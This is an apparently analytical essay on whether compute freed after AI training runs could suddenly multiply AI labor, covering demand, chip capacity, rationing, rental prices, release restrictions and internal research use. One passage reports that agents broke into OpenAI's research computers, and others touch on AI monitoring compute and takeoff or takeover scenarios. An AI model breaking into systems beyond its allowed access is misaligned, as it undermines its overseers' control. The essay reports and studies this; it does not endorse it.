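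Mowshowitz gives more ordinary explanations. Customers disliked several of the Claude models on sale that quarter, Claude Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. Some of these customers will have gone to OpenAI, which then needed more chips to serve them, so demand for AI as a whole may have slowed much less than Anthropic's revenue growth did. The amended filing, as Rijo summarizes it, also gives a net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, which means existing customers were spending about nine times what they had spent earlier (the measure usually looks back a year). Those customers don't look saturated, although a yearly comparison is slow to show a change in the latest quarter.

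Demand could still fall quickly. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing. If sales fall short, the company will have idle machines whether or not it has just finished a training run.

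### Price, ability and the cost of checking

How many copies customers want depends on what a copy costs and what it can do. According to Epoch AI's figures, an hour of software work, such as debugging, costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with an engineer. On price alone, companies would have reason to hand over every such task immediately.

Freed training clusters don't create a sudden surge of AI labor, partly because the estimate covers only tasks the model can do, and nobody knows in advance which tasks those are. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and succeeds half the time, and an engineer who costs $80 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each result. Each attempt then costs $30 with the check, and it takes two attempts on average to get a success, so a finished task costs $60, which is barely less than paying the engineer to do it.

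If the price of an attempt falls from $10 to $1, the finished task still costs $42, because most of the money is spent on checking. If the price stays at $10 but the success rate rises to 90%, the cost drops to $33. A ninefold or tenfold increase in the supply of copies could therefore raise demand less than a moderately better model would. In the formula for the jump, released machines increase the first bracket, (1 + F/S), but the amount of work available for them may depend on the second, w_new / w_old.

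Some tasks need much less human checking, because tests can check a program and another model can review a draft. For these tasks the price of the copies matters more, so released machines could increase the number in use just by making AI cheaper.

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, the price needed to sell a larger quantity follows directly:

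new price / old price = (new quantity / old quantity)^(−1/elasticity)

| Increase in serving capacity | Price cut if elasticity is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 56% | 33% | 18% |
| 200% | 89% | 67% | 42% |

Anthropic could afford nearly all of these price cuts. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Prices could have fallen by 85% on average before sales stopped covering that cost, so only the 89% cut would have lost money on each sale.

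A developer may not want to cut prices. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, the extra copies bring in no extra revenue, and if it is below 1, revenue falls. A profit-seeking developer will therefore use freed machines to serve customers only if demand is elastic enough, or if some customers are willing to pay today's price but can't get served.

There is a little evidence that demand is elastic. Parekh points out that Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% after late August 2026 while rents for Nvidia's B200 chips rose by 48%. If customers had hardly responded to cheaper tokens, developers would have needed fewer chips and rents should have fallen. But new models also came out that autumn, and demand for chips depends on training as well as serving, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price.

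### How many tokens the chips can produce

In May 2026 Epoch AI tried to compare demand and capacity directly. It imagined serving Kimi K2.6 on all of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 chips. At the end of 2025 the world had about 3.4 million of these chips, in 48,000 racks, and they made up roughly 40% of all AI computing capacity.

Epoch AI calculated how many tokens one rack can write in a second, adjusted the result to fit real benchmark runs, and multiplied by the number of racks. It found that a GB200 rack can write about 400,000 tokens a second when each request involves reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000. The 27,000 GB200 racks could write about 11 billion tokens a second, and adding the GB300 racks raises the total to 20 billion.

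Epoch AI estimated how many tokens people might want by looking at the heaviest users. Meta's employees each used around 1 million output tokens a day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. Some of Apple's software engineers could spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. The world has about 30 million software engineers. If the 47% who use AI daily used it as heavily as people at Meta or Apple, they would want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

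| Input per 1,000 tokens written | Capacity, output tokens per second | Share used at 200 million | Share used at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1% | 20% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3% | 67% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 40% | 800% |

The chips could serve all of this demand if requests were short, but only an eighth of the higher estimate if each request had 128,000 tokens of input. They would then have to process 16 times as much text before generating any output, and each input token would take more computation because the model compares it with a longer text. Agents that work through large programs make such long requests.

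The shortage for long sessions is less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI's demand figures assume 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, but the last row compares them with capacity at 128,000 input tokens. If sessions were that long, Meta's total would contain only a fifth as much output, and Apple's $300 would buy about a quarter as much. Demand would then be roughly 30 million to 1.1 billion output tokens a second, compared with a capacity of 500 million. There would be a shortage only if engineers everywhere used AI almost as heavily as Apple allows.

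Epoch AI also assumes that chips process all 128,000 tokens from scratch for each request, although real operators can reuse much of that work. This assumption lowers the estimate, but others raise it. The estimate uses every chip for serving, leaving none for research, and counts only programmers as users. It is also based on Kimi K2.6, which is probably much smaller than the leading models. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token, and Epoch AI guesses that only part of the difference is profit. If a leading model needs four times as much computing per token, every capacity figure in the table falls to about a quarter of its value.

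Actual use was well below the higher estimate. Google said it was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research group Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. These totals probably include input tokens as well as output. If eight out of every nine tokens were input, as in the short requests, providers were generating fewer than 600 million tokens a second. Epoch AI concludes that the Blackwell chips alone could have handled all of this use if the inputs were short or medium-length.

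### Demand that grows faster than supply

Epoch AI's forecast of a crunch depends more on growth rates than on the levels of demand and capacity in May. Epoch AI estimated that capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the tokens processed by Google and by all providers were growing about tenfold. Demand therefore rises by a factor of 2.9 each year relative to capacity. At that rate, demand starting at 4 billion tokens would catch up with capacity in four or five months if capacity started at 6 billion, and in about a year and a half if it started at 20 billion.

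The tenfold figure measures tokens produced, so it can't outpace growth in capacity for long. It has grown faster than chip capacity because some chips were idle and many of the tokens probably came from small models, which need less computing. Once the chips are fully used, token production can grow only as fast as supply, and unmet demand leads to higher prices, quotas or a switch to smaller models. Epoch AI expects all three, with the largest models reserved for work valuable enough to pay for them, such as programming.

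For some purposes, supply has also grown faster than it expected. It later found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would reduce demand's growth relative to supply from 2.9-fold to 2.2-fold. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rest of the growth in capacity has to come from software and from chips better suited to serving models.

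A single developer can get around a worldwide shortage of computing power by outbidding others, and so far the largest developers have. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world has, which is possible because other companies still hold much of the total. Within a few years, the two may hold too large a share to keep growing faster than the total. A developer that wanted to run many more copies would then have fewer outside machines to rent and would depend more on its own training cluster.

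### Rationing in 2026

Companies began turning customers away well before the chips on Epoch AI's list were, in theory, fully used. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, a spring 2026 article, reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March. Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at busy times. Amazon said "capacity constraints" had limited its growth, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked processing power.

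In *SDS 992* of the Super Data Science Podcast, Jon Krohn says that OpenAI stopped accepting new users for its video generator, Sora, to free chips for other uses, and that GitHub stopped taking new subscribers for its programming assistant, Copilot. Orders for Nvidia's data center chips took 36 to 52 weeks to arrive. A developer that underestimated demand in January might therefore have no new chips until the following winter, unless it rented some or took them from research.

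Capacity shortages have affected even the richest companies. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it didn't have enough capacity. Meta told its staff to save tokens. That instruction reflected a shortage of supply, though from outside it could look like weak demand.

Anthropic's peak-hour limits suggest that the shortage was partly a matter of timing. A fleet that is too small for a weekday afternoon may have spare capacity at night, which is why the company also encouraged customers to work at quieter times. Additional machines help most in the busy hours. Anthropic removed the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max subscribers the day it announced its lease of Colossus 1, so it evidently expected customers to use the new capacity right away.

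The company then spent heavily to avoid running short again. In the third quarter of 2026 it had $5.0 billion of short-term compute and made an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss mainly on this compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss exaggerates how much the shortage hurt. But Cape Fear Advisors calculates that compute costs did rise relative to revenue, from 48 cents per dollar the quarter before to 58 cents.

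According to the filing, Anthropic buys such compute "during periods of high demand". A company has good reason to look for idle machines of its own before paying a premium for someone else's. Anthropic was spending most of its compute budget on R&D at the time and still rented extra machines, which suggests that it considered the research worth at least the premium.

### Rents in November and December

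By late November the shortage showed signs of easing. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the hourly rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip to between $10 and $12, according to both 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) and Parekh. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. An index of actual rental deals showed that rents had fallen 24% since mid-October for B300s and 16% since early November for H200s.

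The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* suggested that some developers had reserved more servers than they could use.

凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that contract rents for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for most contracts. Much of the fall came from new supply, and SemiAnalysis thinks it did not reflect weaker demand. For most of 2026, buyers had tied up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years, leaving few for shorter leases. Nvidia and its partners were now preparing more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for leases of one to three years. New US export rules had also forced the owners of about 300 megawatts to look for tenants to replace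 foreign customers.

Musk said that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without especially fast connections, but still rising sharply for large, well-connected ones. Musk has an interest in high rents, but he was also trying to rent chips from others, and would accept only GB300s that were already running.

Anthropic's decision to give up its H200s is ambiguous too. The company had always said it would replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as this became available, so it may have been serving just as many customers on newer machines. Rents had fallen from a very high peak but were still high. SpaceX offered the H200s to new tenants at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53, but that market rate was more than twice the $3 at the top of Denain and Wu's range for the training runs of 2024 and 2025.

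Users also still faced limits. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reports complaints that Google had cut usage limits for AI Ultra subscribers after December 1 without announcing it. Google may have wanted to save money, since flat-fee subscribers cost it more the more they use. The evidence from these weeks fits a market in which small customers could rent chips for early 2027 much more easily than in the summer, while large clusters ready for immediate use remained scarce.

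### What a shortage means for released machines

In a shortage, a developer can put released machines to work at today's price because customers are already waiting. This answers the objection that the copies would have nothing to do, at least for the modest number of machines that a typical run releases. But a shortage doesn't show that customers could use ten or a hundred times as many copies.

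The same shortage makes it unlikely that many machines were idle beforehand. When chips are scarce, customers, researchers and other companies compete for them, and a developer that leaves them unused loses revenue. By the time a training run ends, its managers will probably have decided how to use the machines next. The surge can happen only if the shortage is large enough to keep the released machines busy and the developer values serving customers more than running its next experiment.

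Musk's search for chips illustrates the second condition. He wanted to run Grok on other companies' machines so that SpaceX could train on all the Colossus 2 capacity it hadn't leased out. SpaceX preferred to pay market rents for serving capacity and keep training without a break, rather than turn its training cluster into a serving fleet at the end of each run.

In a glut, machines are easy to find, but they are idle because nobody wants to run more copies of the existing models at the price. If a much better model then arrived, one that succeeded at tasks where its predecessors usually failed, the idle chips could run it immediately, without taking any from research. This is close to Shulman's image of dry tinder, and it could produce a larger surge than the end of a training run. At OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electrical power at the end of 2025, the 300 megawatts of capacity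 that lost foreign tenants would support about 275,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the size of GPT-4.5's training cluster if that had 63,000 H100s.

The surge would then come from a poor forecast of demand. Anyone with money could rent the machines, including rivals of the developer that trained the new model, but only that developer could run copies of the model on them unless it published the weights. If the developer had enough money, it might gain far more capacity in a few weeks by renting than it gained when its own training run finished.

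### Permission to release a model

Developers and governments sometimes restrict a model even when there are machines to run it and customers who want it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes how Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Selected organizations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. A model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, did not go on general sale until June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

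Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government was in practice licensing models, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement and asked for voluntary access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

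Under a ban of this kind, the developer keeps its machines and can still run older models on them, but it loses w_new, the work that each unit of compute could have done with the better model. Releasing more machines from training doesn't help, because they can't run the new model for customers either.

Delay also weakens the link between the end of training and any surge. A developer that has to wait two months for permission is unlikely to keep a training cluster idle, especially if it doesn't know when permission will come. Its serving fleet also keeps growing while it waits, which makes the jump smaller, as a slow switch to serving does.

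A delay can make the improvement in the model itself more sudden. Without restrictions, a developer might introduce a model gradually as it finds capacity. But when a government lifts a ban, the weights may already be on the servers, and the whole serving fleet could switch to the better model within hours or days. AI labor would then jump because of w_new / w_old, even if all the machines that trained the model were already in use for something else.

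A developer's own safety rules can have the same effect as a ban. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in an amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would bring additional safety requirements. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Restrictions on sales don't necessarily stop a developer's own staff from using a model, so a company waiting for permission could still use some of its machines for research.

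## Using released machines for research inside the company

A developer that lacks customers for more copies of its new model, or permission to sell them, can still use them to help develop the next one. This is called internal deployment, and it requires no price cuts or public release. It is also easier to start than selling, because the company's code, data and test results are already on its own computers and its staff know the new model well from building it.

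The copies would join a very small human workforce. Epoch AI estimates that frontier labs, the companies with the most advanced models, have around 10,000 employees in total, many of whom aren't researchers. The example cluster, which could process up to 900 billion tokens a day, would supply the equivalent of between 14,000 and 3.75 million human workers. Even the lowest count is larger than the frontier labs' combined staff, and one company would have all of these workers.

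### How AI 2027 divides the machines

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) details how a leading company might divide its computing if it wanted AI to do its research. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027.

| Use of the company's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
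| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring the AI | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Whole fleet, H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

By late 2027, 6% of the fleet is about a million H100-equivalents. Dean writes in the summary that this could run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The detailed table lists 600,000 copies for the same quarter, each writing 430 tokens a second, which is also about 50 times Epoch AI's figure for human thought. Those 600,000 copies would write 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's users in October 2025. That equals 93 million workers if a working day is 240,000 tokens, or 2.8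 million workers if it is 8 million tokens.

A company can run fewer copies of a model to make each one faster. Dean imagines 1,000 specialized chips running a model with 10 trillion weights. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If the company instead spread the model over groups of ten chips and gave each group only ten tasks at a time, it would get 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but together they would produce only a fifteenth as many tokens.

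In the best-known scenario of AI taking over AI research, the workforce comes from new machines and a small change in how the company divides them, not from a freed training cluster. Training's share of the fleet halves between 2026 and late 2027, but the fleet grows so much that training compute still rises from 1.6 million to 3 million H100-equivalents. Dean also expects the AI researchers to run mostly on chips that the company designed for inference.

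### What has happened to the forecast

Dean got the overall growth about right. If OpenAI's fleet grows from 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to around 7 million at the end of 2026, it will have averaged about 3.8 million over the year, close to his forecast of 4 million. Revenue has grown faster than Dean expected. He predicted that the leading company would reach an annualized $50 billion by the end of 2026. Epoch AI (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion combined by August, so at least one of them had already passed $50 billion.

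Dean's estimates of how the machines are divided, which he calls a best guess, have been less accurate. He put experiments at 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, whereas Epoch AI finds that they used most of it. Some of the gap probably comes from different definitions, because Epoch AI appears to count unreleased models and data generation as experiments, while Dean counts them separately. His total for research and development was 65%, not far below Epoch AI's 74%. For 2025, he put the share used to serve customers at 30%, but it seems to have been about half of the compute.

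Training runs have also turned out smaller than Dean expected. He thought a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would finish in February 2026, but most of the Claude models released that year took less than a fortieth of that compute. A typical run therefore frees far fewer machines when it ends than it would have in his scenario.

Monitoring the AI's work may take more compute than Dean assumed. His estimate was about 5% of the compute used for the work itself, but OpenAI puts the figure at about 20%, according to Mink, a writer for The Rundown AI. At that rate, a company that moved 120,000 chips to internal research would use 100,000 to run copies of the AI and 20,000 to monitor them.

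### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on internal use. According to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices by mid-August, and one in ten used more than $7,000. A second report followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites its median of $2,400 a day for October, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 for the heaviest users.

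In October, each researcher had agents running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. An agent running around the clock works three such days in every 24 hours, so this equals just under two agents running continuously. If all 10,000 employees of frontier labs used agents at that rate, they would keep about 19,000 copies busy, far fewer than the roughly 300,000 the example cluster could run.

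OpenAI doesn't say how much of its computing this takes, but a rough estimate is possible. If 2,000 researchers use an average of $5,000 a day, which is above the median because the heaviest users spend so much, the total is $10 million a day at list prices. If the computing costs OpenAI 15 to 50 cents per dollar of list price and a chip rents for $48 a day, the agents occupy roughly 30,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.5% to 2% of the fleet OpenAI probably had by then, compared with Dean's figure of 4% for 2026.

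Released compute could make a big difference to research because so few machines run copies for it. The relevant comparison is with those machines rather than the serving fleet, since copies that answer customers' questions don't do the company's research. Suppose a training run ends and releases 3% of the company's machines. If half the company's machines serve users, the released ones would add only 6% to serving capacity, but they could multiply the number of copies doing research by 2.5 to 7.

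It is much less clear whether the company could use that many copies immediately. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the improvement.

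Someone has to check which of the AI workers' attempts succeeded. Suppose the example cluster supplies 84,000 workers, one of the lower counts, and each spends an eight-hour day on three-hour tasks. Together they would make 224,000 attempts a day. If a person needed 15 minutes to check each one, the checking would occupy 7,000 people full-time, which is most of the combined staff of the frontier labs. A company with one or two thousand researchers would have to automate nearly all of the checking before it could use the whole cluster.

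### Steps or steady growth

If finished training runs produced surges of AI labor inside the company, agent use should rise in steps. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents looks more like steady, very fast growth. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software companies, gives $14 a day for late March. dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents* gives $162 for July. Spending passed $600 in mid-August and reached $2,400 in October. It therefore grew about 170-fold in roughly seven months, doubling slightly more than once a month. Emberson found about the same recent rate with a method that looks for dates when the growth rate changed.

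There may have been one sudden increase. Willison points out that OpenAI's chart of daily spending was flat from June into July and then rose steeply, and guesses that staff had just received the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model caused the rise, which could have happened on machines that were already running agents.

Another explanation that fits the timing is that some machines moved from reinforcement learning to running agents. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training tasks after finding that agents had broken into its research computers. It restored the service with heavy restrictions, and computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Moving some of those machines to agents would be a small deployment overhang caused by a security problem. But the agents needed so few machines that OpenAI could probably have supplied them without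 the shutdown.

Growth in spending also overstates growth in the number of copies. From mid-August to October, median spending quadrupled, while agents' running time less than doubled, from 3.1 to 5.7 workdays per human workday. The two measures cover slightly different things, but researchers seem to have paid for more expensive models or heavier use of each agent as well as more agents.

### Copies and experiments compete for machines

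AI research consists largely of experiments. A researcher who thinks of a better way to train models tests it by training a small model that way. The copies can supply ideas and code, but the tests need the same chips that run the copies. A company that used every released machine to run AI researchers would have a huge research staff waiting for chips to run its experiments.

This is why Dean keeps the copies at 6%. He argues that with more copies, the company would have plenty of research labor but too little compute for experiments. As the AI researchers improve over 2027, he increases the share for experiments and leaves the copies' share unchanged, because more productive copies make the shortage of experiments worse.

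A simple formula, which is not Dean's, shows how the trade works:

speed of research = copies^a × experiments^(1 − a)

Both quantities are measured in machines. The exponent *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much extra copies help. If *a* is 0.15, doubling only the copies speeds up research by 11%. The best split gives a fraction *a* of the machines to copies, so Dean's late-2027 split of 6 to 35 would be about right for *a* = 0.15.

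Suppose that company finishes a training run and can add 10 machines to the 41 it uses for copies and experiments:

| Where the 10 machines go | Increase in copies | Increase in research speed |
|---|---|---|
| All to copies | 167% | 16% |
| All to experiments | None | 24% |
| Divided like the other 41 | 24% | 24% |

Of the three choices, the one that produces the surge of AI labor is the worst for research. To make the fastest progress, a company would let the number of AI copies grow only about as fast as its total research computing.

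Nobody knows the right value of a, and a higher value would favor copies. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, which implies a = 0.43. It disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company had observed. If that means about 40 times the usual productivity, a is only 0.19. Both values are probably too high for extra copies, because they are based on faster researchers, not more of them. Ten people can't always do in a day what one person does in ten days, since many steps depend on the result of the step before.

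OpenAI's experience in August gives some idea of how a developer reuses machines freed from their original work. On August 7 it restricted Astra to more secure research systems because early tests suggested the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Within days, researchers had found other training and experiments for most of the machines. The episode also shows that a company's own safety rules can restrict a model inside the company, even when nobody is trying to sell it.

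### Can copies make experiments cheaper?

Copies could reduce the need for computing by choosing better experiments, testing ideas on smaller models and stopping runs that are going wrong. If bugs ruin a sixth of a company's experiments, catching them all beforehand would increase the number of successful experiments by as much as adding 20% more machines. In that case, moving some machines from experiments to running copies could speed up research.

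The evidence is strongest that agents can help prevent waste. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, and the company reports that they are very good at fixing problems with its research systems. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, though researchers also had much more computing power than before.

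Choosing what to test is harder. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' judgment. Of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, the researchers credited people. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a fast change between two models. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas.

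METR warns that tests of this ability can mislead, because an agent that finds good solutions to textbook problems may still be unable to improve a leading developer's training methods, which experts have already refined heavily. The Rundown AI reports, however, that in a later assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. Extra AI labor could not have had that effect if experiments were the only thing holding research back. But the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and research with vaguer goals may not have sped up as much.

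A lot of the work also needs few experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates research from engineering, which includes writing code, setting up computers and overseeing training. Copies could do much of the engineering without taking many machines from experiments. As part of that engineering, they could write faster software for running models, which would let the same chips run more copies. For now, OpenAI's agents fail at about 75% of complex tasks of that kind.

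## Estimating the size of the jump

The formula for the jump, (1 + F/S) × (w_new / w_old), multiplies the growth in the number of machines running models by the change in how much work each machine does. Developers' spending gives a rough value for the first factor.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. If it had 50 machines on each and a finished run released 40% of the R&D machines, 20 would move to serving, F/S would be 20/50 = 0.4, and the first factor would be 1.4. Releasing 40% would have raised the factor more in 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference, a ratio of 2.8. F/S would have been 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.1, and the first factor would have been 2.1.

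In the table, the 10% column fits a run that uses a tenth of the year's R&D compute spread over the whole year, and the 40% column fits the same run packed into one quarter. The last column shows the upper limit.

| Developer and period | R&D compute divided by serving | Factor if 10% of R&D is released | If 40% is released | If all of it is released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
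| OpenAI, 2024 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, if a third served users | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 20 | 3.0 | 9.1 | 21 |

Real training runs give values towards the left of the table. At $2 an hour, OpenAI's 2024 inference budget would rent about 103,000 H100s all year. GPT-4.5's training run used perhaps 63,000, which gives a factor of 1.6, or between 1.4 and 2.0 across Epoch AI's range for the cluster. But the run probably ended about five months before customers got the model. If the serving fleet grew eightfold a year during that time, as OpenAI's did in 2025, the 63,000 chips would have given a factor of about 1.3 by the time of release.

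Anthropic's third-quarter bill of $9.9 billion would cover renting about 2.25 million H100s at that price. If a third of them served users, S was 750,000. Freeing the 32,000 to 80,000 chips used in a typical Claude training run would then multiply S by only 1.04 to 1.11.

Slower serving and switching delays reduce these numbers further. For OpenAI's 1.4 in 2025, if the training machines are 70% as effective at serving as the existing machines and take two months to switch, a serving fleet growing fourfold a year would be 1.26 times as large by then. F/S would fall from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.7 / 1.26 = 0.22.

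AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a human professional.) At an eightfold annual growth rate, a jump by a factor of 1.1 equals about two and a half weeks of ordinary growth, a factor of 1.4 equals two months, and the ceiling of 2 equals only four months.

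S depends on which AI copies' work is being compared. The copies that do research inside OpenAI use very few machines, so releasing 3% of the fleet could raise S to between 2.5 and 7 for their work. That is by far the largest jump a training run of ordinary size could plausibly cause. But spending on those copies has been doubling about once a month, and at that pace it would grow by the same factor in six to twelve weeks anyway.

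### Ratios and absolute numbers

A jump can be large as a ratio but still involve a small workforce. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 15 digital workers per chip. At that rate, using the R&D half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents to run digital workers would add about 13 million of them. Releasing 40% of that half would add 5 million, and releasing 10% would add 1.3 million.

These numbers are as uncertain as the rate used to calculate them. The two ends of Epoch AI's interval for that rate give 700,000 and 540 million instead of 13 million.

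Z.ai's R&D budget for the first half of 2025 was enough to rent about 21,000 H100s. Moving 40% of those chips to serving would have made its serving fleet nine times as large, but at 15 AI workers per chip, this would have added only about 120,000 workers. OpenAI would have added ten times as many workers, even though its serving fleet would have grown by only 10%.

If a developer has no serving fleet, the jump can only be measured as a number of copies, not as a ratio. Karnofsky's example is close to this case, and the number there was several hundred million.

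That count depends on a very large training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP over three months, more than most 2026 Claude models needed, requires a cluster that performs about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) guessed that an AGI would need 10^16 FLOP/s to run with 2020 algorithms, so the cluster could run 1,300 copies. At Epoch AI's rate for GPT-5, the same cluster would supply about 470,000 workers. Davidson warns that if AGI takes very little computing to train, developers may not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much.

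### The new model on the old machines

A developer can load a better model onto its serving fleet as well as the released machines, so a larger fleet makes the new workforce bigger and the released machines a smaller part of it. Suppose two developers each release 100,000 chips from training, and one already serves users with 50,000 chips and the other with 900,000. At 15 workers per chip, the first can run 2.25 million workers with the new model, two-thirds of them on released machines. The second can run 15 million, a tenth of them on released machines.

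The next table gives the total jump for several values of both factors. The percentages are the released machines' share of the added labor, calculated as (F/S × w_new) / ((1 + F/S) × w_new − w_old).

| F/S | Same work per unit of compute | Half as much again | Three times as much | Old model couldn't do the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 (100%) | 1.65 (23%) | 3.3 (13%) | No ratio (9%) |
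| 0.4 | 1.4 (100%) | 2.1 (55%) | 4.2 (38%) | No ratio (29%) |
| 2 | 3 (100%) | 4.5 (86%) | 9 (75%) | No ratio (67%) |

The last column probably understates the released machines' role because it is calculated as if the whole serving fleet switches to the new kind of work. Customers will still want translations and bug fixes, and if the fleet stays busy with those, released machines might do most of the new work at first. How long this lasts depends on price, since customers who will pay far more for the new work can displace those who want translations.

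Replacing the old model everywhere can also waste compute. If the new model needs three times as much compute per attempt and succeeds twice as often, it does only two-thirds as much work per unit of compute on tasks the old model could handle. The developer would do better to keep the old model for those tasks and use the new one where the old one fails.

### Would a slightly weaker model already be doing the work?

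The "no ratio" column matters only if the old model was doing almost none of the work. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that this is unlikely. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world.

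In support of this, Christiano argued that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have justified raising half as much to train one that would merely transform the world, because it would have earned them six months of extraordinary profits. In the formula, w_old should therefore never be far below w_new.

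Davidson simulated a similar scenario to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that the second kind of AI needs about 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. In the simulation, investment grows during the transition and AI speeds up its own development. The median result is about three years.

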